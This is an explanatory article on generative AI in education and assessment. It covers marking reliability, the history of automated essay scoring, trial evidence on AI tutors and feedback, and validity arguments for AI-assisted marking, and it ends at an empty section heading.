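# Generative AI in education and assessment: benefits, cheating and grading shared between humans and AI

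## What assessment is for and how generative AI entered it

Educational assessment means setting students tasks and judging what they produce to find out what they know or can do. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech or code on request. Schools and universities are mostly concerned with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Students can use them to produce the work they hand in, and teachers or examination bodies can use them to mark it. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, dates the arrival of widely accessible generative AI to 2023. Its 2024 policy paper describes new opportunities to improve assessment and new risks for work that students do outside examinations.

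Teachers assess for two broad reasons. Formative assessment guides further learning. For example, a teacher might read a set of drafts, see that half the class has misunderstood the question, and teach the point again. In *Inside the black box*, Wiliam and Black (1998) judged formative assessment by whether teachers changed their teaching in response to the evidence. Summative assessment counts towards a result, as a final examination does. The stakes depend on what follows from that result. The Congressional Research Service's *Basic Concepts and Technical Considerations in Educational Assessment*, a primer for the US Congress, gives the high-stakes example of a state examination that decides whether a student receives a high-school diploma.

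A mark is the score or grade that one piece of work receives, and "marking", "grading" and "scoring" all mean the same thing. The construct is the knowledge or skill that the assessment is meant to measure. Examiners mark work using a rubric, a set of written criteria that English examination boards call a mark scheme. Some mark schemes give a single correct answer, and others list points that each earn credit. Mark schemes for essays usually describe levels of performance. The examiner picks the level whose description best fits the essay, then chooses an exact mark within it.

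Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for their proposed uses, according to the US testing profession's *Standards* (quoted in Shepard, 2016). A test is therefore valid only for particular interpretations and uses. A timed essay might be good evidence that a student can build an argument under pressure but poor evidence that they can carry out six weeks of research. Reliability is a narrower concept, the extent to which the same work would get the same mark from another marker, or from the same marker on another occasion.

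### Why competent examiners disagree

Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019) argues that two examiners can give the same essay different marks without either making an error, because the words of a mark scheme leave room for more than one legitimate reading. In its example, a geography essay sits on the border between "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge" of the effects of an earthquake, and one examiner gives it 7 while another gives it 8. Not every mark is legitimate, however, and good training and well-written mark schemes narrow the range.

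English examination boards can measure the disagreement because they check their examiners during live marking. Senior examiners mark a sample of responses in advance and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The boards then mix these responses, known as seeds, into each examiner's allocation without identifying them. Seeds typically make up about 5% of the allocation. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics* (2018), used about 16.4 million such comparisons and double-marked responses from summer 2017 to estimate how likely a student was to receive the grade that the definitive marks would have produced. The probability was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature.

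The second figure is close to one half, but most misses were by only one grade. In every qualification, the probability of receiving the definitive grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95. The comparison also counts other legitimate marks as misses, which makes essay subjects look worse than they are. On the other hand, some examiners may have remembered a seed they had seen before, which would make marking look more consistent than it was.

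Marks can vary much more without an examination board's procedures. Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, gave one student paper to 90 teachers in a single US school district, all trained in the same approach to assessing writing. Among the 73 who used a 100-point scale, marks ran from 50 to 96. This range is not a fair estimate of how much trained examiners with a shared mark scheme would differ, because each teacher had to devise the point values for their own rubric. Brimi also concedes that personal views may have affected the marks, since the student's paper argued that abortion should be illegal. The study repeated a 1912 experiment in which Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott found that marks for the same paper could differ by 35 or 40 points.

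Setting only multiple-choice questions would make markers agree, but Ofqual notes that it is much less clear that such questions can test whether a student can construct an argument. Reliability would rise, but the exam would assess a narrower range of skills. Marking is not the only source of unreliability either. The same student might have done better on another day, or with a question about Banquo instead of Lady Macbeth.

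This matters for machine marking because developers usually judge an AI marker (a system that takes a student's response and proposes or awards a mark) by how closely it matches human marks. Human marks for the same response vary very little in mathematics but more in English literature.

### How a language model produces an essay or a mark

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of text to predict the next token from the ones before it, then usually train it to follow instructions. When a user types a request, or prompt, the model calculates how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. This process produces an essay when the prompt is an essay question, and a mark, perhaps with reasons, when the prompt contains a mark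 scheme, a student's answer and an instruction to award a mark.

The model therefore produces an essay and a mark by the same process, which creates several problems for marking. According to Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, the same prompt can yield different outputs, even under settings meant to remove the randomness. The probability the model assigns to a token indicates how likely that wording is, not how likely the mark is to be right. The reasons the model gives for a mark may not describe how it arrived at it. Williamson concludes that no current AI system exercises academic judgement. That conclusion depends on defining judgement as deliberation, and it leaves open whether the marks are any good, which only testing can show.

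### Machine marking since the 1960s

Ellis Page taught high-school English in the 1950s and noticed that the mathematics teachers had better weekends because, as he told Education Week (1995), he had "a box of papers to grade" and they did not. He began Project Essay Grade in December 1964, when he was at the University of Connecticut.

Page describes the method in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967). At least four teachers judged each of 272 school essays, and clerks typed the essays onto punched cards. A program then took 30 measurements of each essay, such as its length, the number of commas and the average word length. Page called these measurements "proxes" because they approximated the qualities a human judge cares about, which he called "trins". For example, the proportion of uncommon words is a prox for the trin of apt word choice. Finally,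 a standard regression found the weights that made the 30 proxes best predict the teachers' ratings.

The weighted proxes correlated with those ratings at 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In a stricter test, Page took the weights from one half of a set of essays and used them to grade the other 138. He then printed the correlations among five judges, four of them human, under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" The correlations ran from 0.44 to 0.61, and their pattern did not reveal which judge was the computer.

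The program relied on simple proxes. Average word length (0.51) and variation in word length (0.53) were among the best single predictors of the human rating, while spelling errors mattered less (−0.21). Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order, so an essay with the words of each sentence shuffled would have kept nearly all of its measurements. He argued that the aim was to simulate the human rating, by whatever method. The program was impressive at predicting how teachers would rate essays written in good faith, but its scores were weaker evidence of writing ability, since a student who knew the formula could have used long words to raise their score.

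Later systems kept Page's basic design and improved its components. Developers trained a program on human-marked essays to predict marks from features of the text, sometimes more than a thousand. Such programs have long scored essays in the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The essays in this research are mostly short, around 300 words, and their marks depend more on writing quality than on content.

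Short-answer grading developed separately and has the opposite aim, which is to check whether two or three sentences contain the right idea, however clumsily put. A list of acceptable spellings is enough when the answer is "oxygen", but the program has to recognise paraphrase when students can express a correct explanation in dozens of ways. The hardest questions to grade are those whose range of right answers nobody can predict. One successful approach matches a new answer to similar ones that a person has already marked.

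In both fields, researchers later moved from hand-picked features to neural networks, which find their own patterns in the marked responses. They then took up language models that someone else had already trained on general text. They could "fine-tune" such a model, meaning train it a little further, on marked answers to the question at hand. Or they could skip that step and simply give a general model like GPT-4 the mark scheme in a prompt. Williamson compares the four types, and the differences that matter most are these:

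| | Engine with hand-picked features | Neural network trained from scratch | Fine-tuned language model | General language model with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from human-marked responses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experts can trace how a mark arose | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same response always gets the same mark | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Builder controls the training data | Yes | Yes | Only the fine-tuning data | No |
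| Can pick up bias from human marking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can pick up bias from other training data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows why general models, in the last column, are appealing. Examination boards in England write new questions for every session and almost never try them out beforehand, so they have no stock of marked answers on which to train an engine. A general model doesn't need one. But the board loses the complete consistency that even crude engines had, and it depends on a supplier who may update the model without notice. The "No" under bias from human marking needs a small qualification, because users often put a few marked examples into the prompt, and those could pass on a marker's habits. For all four types, Williamson leaves the reliability of the marks to be judged on evidence from the particular use.

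### The first reviews of ChatGPT in education

Educators began evaluating ChatGPT almost at once. The best-known early survey is *ChatGPT for good?* (2023), by Kasneci, Sessler and colleagues. TUM (2023), the Munich university where most of them worked, dates the preprint to 30 January, two months after ChatGPT's release.

Kasneci and colleagues listed many possible gains. Students would get practice questions, step-by-step explanations, summaries of hard texts and help with their writing, and learners with disabilities would get new kinds of support. Teachers would get lesson plans, quizzes and partly automated grading, in which the software highlighted an essay's strengths and weaknesses. The risks included bias, breaches of privacy and copyright, cost, energy use, and too much reliance on the software by both students and teachers. Teachers would also find it harder to tell a student's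 text from a machine's, and New York City's education department had already banned ChatGPT from school devices and networks for that reason. Kasneci and colleagues expected detection tools to help somewhat, but in the long run they put more hope in changing what teachers ask students to do.

Kasneci and colleagues' preprint is, by their own description, a position paper rather than a set of findings about ChatGPT. The research available to them mostly concerned older systems, such as GPT-3 and BERT, doing particular jobs like writing reading-comprehension questions. One of the few ChatGPT results they had was its score at or near the pass mark on the US medical licensing examination. For teachers' views, they relied on studies of earlier educational AI.

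By August 2024 there was more research to review, but still not much. Zhao, Chapman and Sabet (2024), in *Generative AI and Educational Assessments*, searched three databases, found 2,084 records and kept 19 empirical studies, only three of them about schools. Many of the studies recorded what teachers or students thought of the technology, while others tested it on a task. In Sweden, Farazouli and colleagues had university teachers mark answers written by ChatGPT, and the teachers passed between 37.5% and 85.7% of them. They also grew suspicious of genuine student writing and marked it more harshly. In Poland, Jukiewicz compared ChatGPT's marks for programming work with a teacher's and found a correlation of 0.81, with ChatGPT slightly stricter. Gruenhagen and colleagues surveyed 337 Australian students and found that more than a third had used a chatbot for help with assessments, often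 without regarding it as a breach of the rules.

Zhao and colleagues listed the same dangers as Kasneci's group, chiefly misconduct and the loss of independent thinking. Their support for the second was thin. They cite a survey of 53 students at one Albanian university, in which those who relied more on AI had weaker problem-solving abilities. This correlation cannot show which came first, since students who struggle with problems have more reason to ask for help. None of the 19 studies, as the review summarizes them, compares what students learned with and without the software. The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries, all long superseded. Both reviews are now best read as a record of what people hoped and feared, with some early measurements.

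### Authorship and marking

Research on "AI in assessment" includes studies of whose work is being marked and studies of who or what marks it. Farazouli's study, in which teachers marked text that no student had written, is of the first kind. Jukiewicz's is of the second, since it used software to mark work from a programming course.

A mark can lose its meaning because the student did not do the work or because the marking is poor. If a chatbot wrote the essay, even an accurate mark measures the chatbot's work. If the student wrote it but the AI marker rewards long words, the mark reflects the student's vocabulary. Fixing one problem does not fix the other. A supervised exam gives good grounds for believing that the student did the work but does not improve the marking, and a second examiner makes the mark more reliable but does not show who wrote the script. Hybrid grading, in which a person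 and an AI marker both contribute to the marks that a group of students receives, divides up the marking. However well it works, someone still has to establish who wrote the script.

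## Using AI for practice, feedback and teachers' time

Many of the gains that Kasneci and colleagues listed in 2023 concern the time before a final mark, when students practise and revise and teachers comment on drafts. The most important question at this stage is whether students learn more, and researchers have tested this in more than a dozen randomised trials. Students in these trials are randomly assigned to get the software or not, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

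### Practice scores and exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known of these trials. It took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked through practice problems and took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

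Only the practice period differed between classes. One group had just their textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat window much like ChatGPT's. A third used GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had hidden instructions to give hints instead of answers. Those instructions also included the correct solution and common student mistakes.

The first version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Students without AI averaged 0.28 during practice. GPT Base raised this by 0.14, or 48%, and GPT Tutor by 0.36, or 127%. On the exam, students who had practised without AI averaged 0.32. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower, or about five marks out of 100. Those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored about the same as the group without AI. The 2025 *PNAS* version has the same percentages.

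GPT Base, which used GPT-4, was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it "What is the answer?", the most common student message. To check whether wrong answers had misled the students, Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which the chatbot often made mistakes with problems on which it rarely did. Its mistakes lowered practice scores sharply but had little effect on scores for the matching exam problems. The researchers concluded that students did badly in the exam mainly because they had used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. If so, today's far more accurate models would raise practice scores further but would not remove the loss in the exam.

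Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that the team had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions and that long-term effects need much more research. The trial also covered only one subject in one school, when chatbots were new.

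### Why performance with AI differs from learning

A score achieved with AI measures the student and the software together. Learning, meaning what the student can still do without the software, depends largely on the effort of working things out. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, use a simple economic model in which a student divides effort between research and writing. Both build knowledge, and writing also produces the essay. If the student uses AI as a tutor, each minute of research yields more knowledge. If AI writes the essay, its quality no longer depends on the student's work, so the student puts less effort into both activities and learns less. In the model, AI's overall effect on learning can therefore be positive or negative.

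In a spring 2025 experiment, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as CRISPR gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. Some were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of them did. In a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. Some of this gain may be spurious, because more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the test's rules. Nobody broke the rules in a surprise test a week later, and the AI group still led by 3.9 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time.

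A research assistant also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Students who had ChatGPT do the work for them handed in much better essays than the control group, by 1.5 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread). When they wrote without AI a week later, their essays were slightly worse than the control group's. This fits the model well, but only six or seven students used ChatGPT this way, and they had chosen to do so.

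Other trials found the same gap between assisted and unaided work. The figures below, most of them from Contractor and Reyes' survey of the literature, compare students who had AI with students who did not:

| Trial | Students | Work done with AI | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics in Turkey, GPT Base | 839 across all groups | 48% higher | 0.19 SD lower |
| School mathematics in Turkey, GPT Tutor | As above | 127% higher | 0.01 SD lower |
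| Java exercise at TU Munich, ChatGPT | 275 across all groups | Higher | 0.01 SD lower |
| Java exercise at TU Munich, purpose-built tutor | As above | Higher | 0.07 SD lower |
| Python lessons for ages 10–17 | 69 | 1.67 SD higher | 0.05 SD lower at once, 0.41 SD higher after a week |
| Essay at Middlebury College | 211 | 0.34 SD higher | 0.24 SD higher after a week |

Most of the small differences in the last column, and both positive ones, could be due to chance, but the 0.19 SD loss in Turkey is less likely to be.

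The Middlebury students spent the same time on the task with or without AI, since they had little else to do in the laboratory. At home, many students use AI to finish sooner. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% for high school students and 9.0% for middle school students, and did not detectably change for ten- and eleven-year-olds.

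In a separate set of college placement tests, students also got faster at word problems, but only when unsupervised. The odds of a correct answer on a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones. It is hard to see how a change in the curriculum or the students could move the two results in opposite directions. Still, Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI. The 25% figure comes from 6,698 answers, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS.

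### How the design of a tutor changes the result

GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same model, so the difference in exam scores came from the instructions. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues put more work into the instructions for a tutor they built for a Harvard physics course. According to KQED, they told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes he planned to use in class.

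Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the trial. In autumn 2023, 194 students took one lesson in class and one at home with the tutor, in consecutive weeks. Half had the tutor first. In preliminary results, students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and their gain over the pre-test was about twice as large with the AI. The class was a strong comparison because its instructors had refined it over years and students solved problems together instead of listening to a lecture. But students used the tutor at home and at their own pace, which may explain part of the gain, and two lessons are too few to show whether the advantage lasts over a course. Kestin thinks AI tutors should prepare students for in-person teaching and should not replace it.

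The LearnLM team at Google and Eedi (2025) ran a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Eedi runs a mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a Google model fine-tuned for teaching. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform showed a ready-made hint or opened a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person working alone or LearnLM supervised by a person, who approved, edited or replaced every message before the pupil saw it.

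Both kinds of tutor did far better than hints at helping pupils correct the original mistake. The first question on the next topic was a harder test. Pupils answered it correctly 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM session, 60.7% after a session with a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's lead over hints is well supported. Its 5.5-point lead over human tutors is less certain, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The human supervisors found five factual errors in LearnLM's 3,617 messages, but they often stepped in when its questions went on too long and pupils lost patience. The results therefore apply to an AI tutor supervised by an expert who reads every message. The companies that made the product also ran the trial.

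Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers gave students the same AI tool but steered some of them towards using it to learn. In four of them, steering raised scores on tests taken without AI by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, students using a tutor at TU Munich learned no more than those using plain ChatGPT, and written advice at the University of Nottingham led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but didn't raise their exam scores. Written advice did raise scores in one of the other four experiments, so its value remains unclear.

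The large AI companies now sell chatbots with a "study" or "learning" mode based on the same idea. *TeachLM* (2025) criticises these modes because, when a student is confused, they usually rephrase the problem without finding out what the student has misunderstood. The paper was promoting an alternative, training models on records of real teaching, and its criticism predates the current models. But a teacher can easily check whether a tutor still has this problem by giving it a typical wrong answer.

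### What the trials show when pooled

Contractor and Reyes combined the results of 14 trials in a meta-analysis, leaving out their own. They accepted only randomised trials with at least 50 students, a control group without AI, and a test taken without AI. The average gain was 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The gain is larger than the 0.10 SD typical of education trials and smaller than the 0.29 SD for human tutoring programmes.

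Results vary widely around the average. In the largest trial, students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks and gained 0.26 SD. The second largest was the Turkish trial, which found a loss from GPT Base. In the third largest, 759 secondary students in Nigeria practised English with a chatbot in after-school sessions led by teachers. They gained 0.24 SD on the researchers' test and 0.21 SD on the school's regular exam, though the extra teaching may explain part of the gains. The fourth, at Nottingham, had 572 students learn Esperanto and found no clear effect. Several of the biggest gains, including one of 0.86 SD, come from trials with fewer than 200 students. Small trials give less certain estimates, and researchers may be less inclined to publish them when they find no effect.

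Meta-analyses with looser rules can badly overstate learning. The children learning Python did 1.67 SD better while they had AI but no better in the test immediately afterwards. A reviewer who counted the first result as learning would report an enormous gain, although the test found none. Weak comparison groups cause a similar error, because a new course that includes AI may beat an old one for reasons unrelated to AI. Many studies are also short. The Munich exercise lasted 90 minutes and the Nottingham practice about 20, which is too little time for students to form a habit of relying on AI or for the novelty to wear off.

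*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant differences by length of study, type of test or version of the model. This is only weak evidence that these factors don't matter, because a meta-analysis can easily miss a real difference when its studies vary in many other ways. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis of mathematics learning designed to be updated as new studies appear, lists some of those ways, including what students use AI for and whether they work alone, together or with a teacher. A school choosing an AI tutor would learn more from a trial of a similar tutor that ended with a test taken without AI than from the average effect across all studies.

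### Faster and more frequent feedback

A teacher with 150 essays to mark may take weeks to return comments, and by then the class has moved on. A language model can comment on each draft in seconds. If the comments help, the student should do better on the next piece of work done without AI.

Arnaud Chevalier, Jakub Orzech and Petar Stankov used that test. IZA, the institute that published their paper, describes a randomised trial in which undergraduates received feedback from a human grader, ChatGPT 3.5 or ChatGPT 4, and neither they nor their instructors knew which. On the next assignment, students with feedback from ChatGPT 4 did as well as those with human feedback, and students with feedback from ChatGPT 3.5 did worse. Every group received feedback, so the trial did not measure how much any of it helped compared with none. It does show that the choice of model can matter, an effect the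 university meta-analysis did not detect. As graders, both versions of ChatGPT, which are now obsolete, were too generous and gave the same work very different marks on different occasions.

More frequent feedback has had weaker results. Contractor and Reyes summarise two experiments at a Chinese high school in which physics students received AI feedback on their homework for five weeks. Their gains on the end-of-term exam, taken without AI, ranged from 0.03 to 0.21 standard deviations, and none was clearly different from zero.

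Students also have to act on the comments. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington state who used an AI grading platform with their classes. Students submitted 936 pieces of work, but on average only 8.7% of students resubmitted any. Most of the feedback therefore led to no new draft on the platform, though the 8.7% figure understates students' interest in revising because some teachers had not allowed resubmission.

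The teachers thought better of the AI's comments than of its scores. They often described the comments as specific and useful as a first draft, but the scores were erratic. When one marine biology teacher set an assessment out of 10, the platform scored some students out of 20. Other teachers found that it deducted points for things not in the rubric. An English teacher's students were puzzled to receive warm comments with a low score. Teachers were also divided on the comments. Of the 13 who returned a survey, 57% called the feedback clear and actionable and 42% did not find it useful, including 18% who called it incorrect or misleading. The teachers were volunteers, so they probably liked AI more than most of their colleagues did.

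One science teacher asked a class whether AI could grade all their work, and every student said no. They wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions. The teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than their own, and the students were happy to use it to check their work before handing it in.

### Disabled students and second-language writers

AI can explain a text in simpler words, turn speech into writing, or correct the grammar of someone writing in a second language. The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026), written with the charity Advance HE, draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff, mostly in English higher education. It concludes that there "may be particular pedagogical benefits" for students who are disabled or neurodivergent, or whose first language is not English. This is a reasonable expectation, but the conversations cannot show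 whether these students learn more when they use AI.

There is some measured evidence that AI helps second-language learners. The Nigerian trial found gains in English, measured without AI present. *The Active Learning–GenAI Synergy Framework*, a study of writing in English as a foreign language, reports much larger improvements, but the comparison was not randomised. The students with AI were also taught through active learning, while the others had more passive lessons, so the study cannot separate the effect of AI from that of better teaching.

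What the teacher wants to assess also matters for these students. Help with grammar may let a history student show what they know about the French Revolution, but in an English writing course it does some of the work the student is there to learn to do.

### Writing questions and saving teachers' time

Teachers and students can both ask a model for practice questions, hints, worked solutions and rubrics. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 participants. Those who received ChatGPT's mathematics hints improved by 17%, against 1.85% for those who received no help. The difference between ChatGPT's hints and those written by human tutors was not statistically significant. In Tian and colleagues' study, over 60% of the surveyed teachers could use the AI-written rubrics, most of them after minor changes.

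Ready-made material can also tempt teachers to do less of their own thinking. "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching" reports an experiment that Sungu, Angela Duckworth and others ran in spring 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of Turkish private schools. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI to produce homework, notes and lesson plans "with very minimal interaction", and that the results are not good enough. Students make much the same mistake when they paste a question into a chatbot and copy the answer.

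There is less evidence that AI saves teachers time on feedback and marking than there is on learning. The time saved is the minutes a teacher normally spends on a piece of work, minus the minutes spent setting up the software, reading its comments, checking them against the student's work and correcting them. Suppose a teacher spends ten minutes on an essay, six reading it and four writing comments. If the teacher still reads the essay and takes two minutes to check the AI's comments, the saving is two minutes. The saving is eight minutes only if the teacher no longer reads the essay.

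The teachers in Tian and colleagues' study believed that the platform saved time, but the researchers did not time anyone. One English teacher said that students normally waited two to three weeks to get their writing back. Faster feedback for students does not necessarily mean less work for the teacher, though. When the researchers sorted the teachers' remarks by theme, they counted 9 about saving time and 29 about difficulties in setting up the tool. A mathematics teacher said that the time saved was great, but only if the comments were ones the teacher would have made, because "otherwise I have to re-do it anyway."

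The British tutoring trial came closer to measuring how much work checking takes. Supervising tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with no change or a change of only one or two characters, and 82.4% of the tutors chose "supporting multiple students at the same time" as the most useful feature. But the trial counted edits and did not measure the time spent checking, and even a tutor who approves a message unchanged has to read the conversation and decide that the message is right.

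## Setting out what a mark claims about a student

A poor comment on a draft does limited harm, because the student can ignore it and the teacher can correct it. A final mark matters more, because people who never see the work rely on it. If a university gives a history essay 68 out of 100, an admissions tutor may take that to mean the student can argue from evidence. Anyone deciding whether students may use AI for the essay, or whether AI may mark it, first has to write down what the mark should show about the student.

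Measurement specialists call this a validity argument. Michael Kane, who developed the version described here, divides the work in two. The assessor lists the claims that connect a student's performance to the use someone makes of the mark, then weighs the evidence for and against each claim. The claims form a chain, in which each conclusion is the starting point for the next. Suppose students have two weeks at home to write 2,000 words on how far the Treaty of Versailles caused the fall of the Weimar Republic, and one of them gets 68:

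| Step | Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from performance to score | The 68 reflects the quality of the argument in this essay | A rubric about argument, and trained markers who agree |
| Generalisation: from score to similar tasks | The student would get about 68 for essays on other topics in the course | Marks for several essays on different topics |
| Extrapolation: from similar tasks to ability outside the test | The student can weigh conflicting accounts of the past in later study or work | A match between essay marks and the quality of later research |
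| Decision | The student is ready for a master's degree in history | The later results of students admitted with similar marks |

A break at any step undermines the steps after it. For example, the marker may be right about this essay, but the student may have picked the one topic they knew well. The 68 would then be a poor guide to their other essays, and so to their readiness for a master's degree.

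Specialists disagree about whether the last step, justifying how a score is used, belongs in the same argument as justifying what the score means. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the two are separate and need different methods. Even with good evidence that the essay measures historical argument, whether a university should use it to select students also depends on what happens to those it turns away. Kane covers meaning and use in one argument, but on either view the university has to justify both.

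Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the US testing organisation ETS, described two general threats to these claims. A test can measure too little of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores can depend on something outside the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). The Weimar essay measures too little if the course also aims to teach students to read original documents and the essay never requires it, and its scores depend on something irrelevant if students lose marks for spelling. Messick thought that every test has both problems to some degree, so an assessor has to judge whether they are large enough to mislead anyone. He also recommended looking for rival explanations of a score. For example, a pupil with a low mark in a spelling dictation may have been unable to hear the words rather than unable to spell them.

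### Where undisclosed AI use breaks the chain

Kane's four steps assume that the performance is the student's own. Williamson reproduces a version by Shaw and Crisp, designed for traditional examinations, that adds an earlier step, which requires the task to draw out a performance that reflects the construct. Undisclosed AI use undermines this earlier step.

If a chatbot wrote the Weimar essay, 68 can still be a fair mark for the text. It may also predict the mark for the student's next essay, since a student who uses the same chatbot again will probably get about 68 again. But it doesn't show what the student can do without the chatbot, and a teacher who checks only that the student's homework marks are consistent won't notice the problem.

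Many students use AI for only part of the work. A history essay can still be evidence that a student can construct a historical argument if AI helped with the grammar, but most of that evidence is lost if a chatbot supplied the thesis and the counterarguments. The marker cannot tell these cases apart when students do not disclose how they used AI.

Researchers have looked for this break by comparing homework with exams. *Argus* (2026) presents a system that scores students' homework for signs of AI use. In spring 2020, before ChatGPT existed, students with higher scores did slightly better in exams (a correlation of 0.16). In spring 2026, students with higher scores did much worse, with correlations of about −0.52 in both midterms and −0.31 in the final exam, which involved less coding. The 2020 result shows that the system was not simply picking out the habits of weak students. It is still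 unclear from the 2026 results whether the AI use or the weak understanding came first.

*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) compares homework marks with exam marks. The correlation was about 0.50 in business calculus, but homework marks did not predict exam marks in a more advanced calculus course. In one linear algebra class the correlation was −0.18, which the paper calls a "smoking gun". That phrase overstates the evidence, because chance could easily produce a correlation this small in a class of ordinary size.

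A change of exam format at one university had a larger effect. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) describes a compulsory course that replaced a take-home exam, in which students could use AI, with a supervised one. The content, grading and examiner stayed the same. Between 2% and 6% of students failed each year from 2021 to 2024, and 18.4% failed the supervised exam in 2025. Some of the rise may come from the pressure of a supervised exam or from other changes that year. Still, the two exams clearly did not support the same claim about who had met the standard.

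Course grades have changed less than these results might suggest. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 138,386 students at a US university from 2016 to 2025. They compared courses that relied heavily on unsupervised work with courses that did not. After ChatGPT's release, grades in the first group showed no robust rise relative to the second, and the researchers could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale. Students' pre-college test scores also predicted their grades about as well as they had before the release. Earlier studies in Israel and Texas found that grades rose in courses more exposed to AI, but the Israeli rise was only 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100.

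These findings do not rule out a serious problem in individual assignments. The mark on a take-home essay can become much less informative about a student while the course grade remains mostly as informative as before. A course grade combines many pieces of work, and instructors at the US university had been moving back towards supervised assessment since the pandemic. Where instructors give out a fixed share of A grades, a general improvement in homework would also not show up in course grades.

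### Where an AI marker breaks the chain

When a student writes an essay unaided and an AI marks it, the weak point is the scoring. Suppose one student makes an original argument about Weimar in plain words, and another restates the textbook in ornate prose. A historian might give them 72 and 55. An AI marker that responds mainly to vocabulary would give the second student the higher mark. It would miss the quality of the argument and reward vocabulary, which the essay isn't meant to test.

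Comparing the AI's marks with human marks may not expose this fault. In most classes, students who argue well also tend to write fluently, so an AI that responds to vocabulary will agree with the historian about most of them. Williamson reports that designers of older systems sometimes had to decide whether to include response length, which brought the marks closer to human ones but was not part of the construct. Agreement alone supports the claim that the system predicts human marks, but it does not show that the system marks for the same reasons or improves on human marking.

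Language models make the reasons for a mark harder to establish. Ofqual requires marking to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's response. Williamson points out that an exam board could give a model an entire essay and still not know, without further tests, whether the mark depended only on the first half.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at ETS (2025), in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, set out the extra evidence an examination body should collect when it uses generative AI for marking. It should record why it chose the model and how it wrote the prompt, show that scores stay consistent over time, and check more carefully for unfairness to particular groups. Casabianca and colleagues ask for more evidence than they would from an older scoring engine because nobody chose the features a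 language model uses or tied them to the rubric. The case for the model's marks therefore depends heavily on how well they match human marks, which need good evidence of their own. If the human markers were also swayed by fluent prose, close agreement would only show that they and the model had made the same mistake.

An AI marker can also damage the later steps if students learn what it rewards and practise vocabulary instead of argument. A trial on essays written for human readers would miss this, because those students had no reason to write for the machine.

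### Whether validity matters more than cheating

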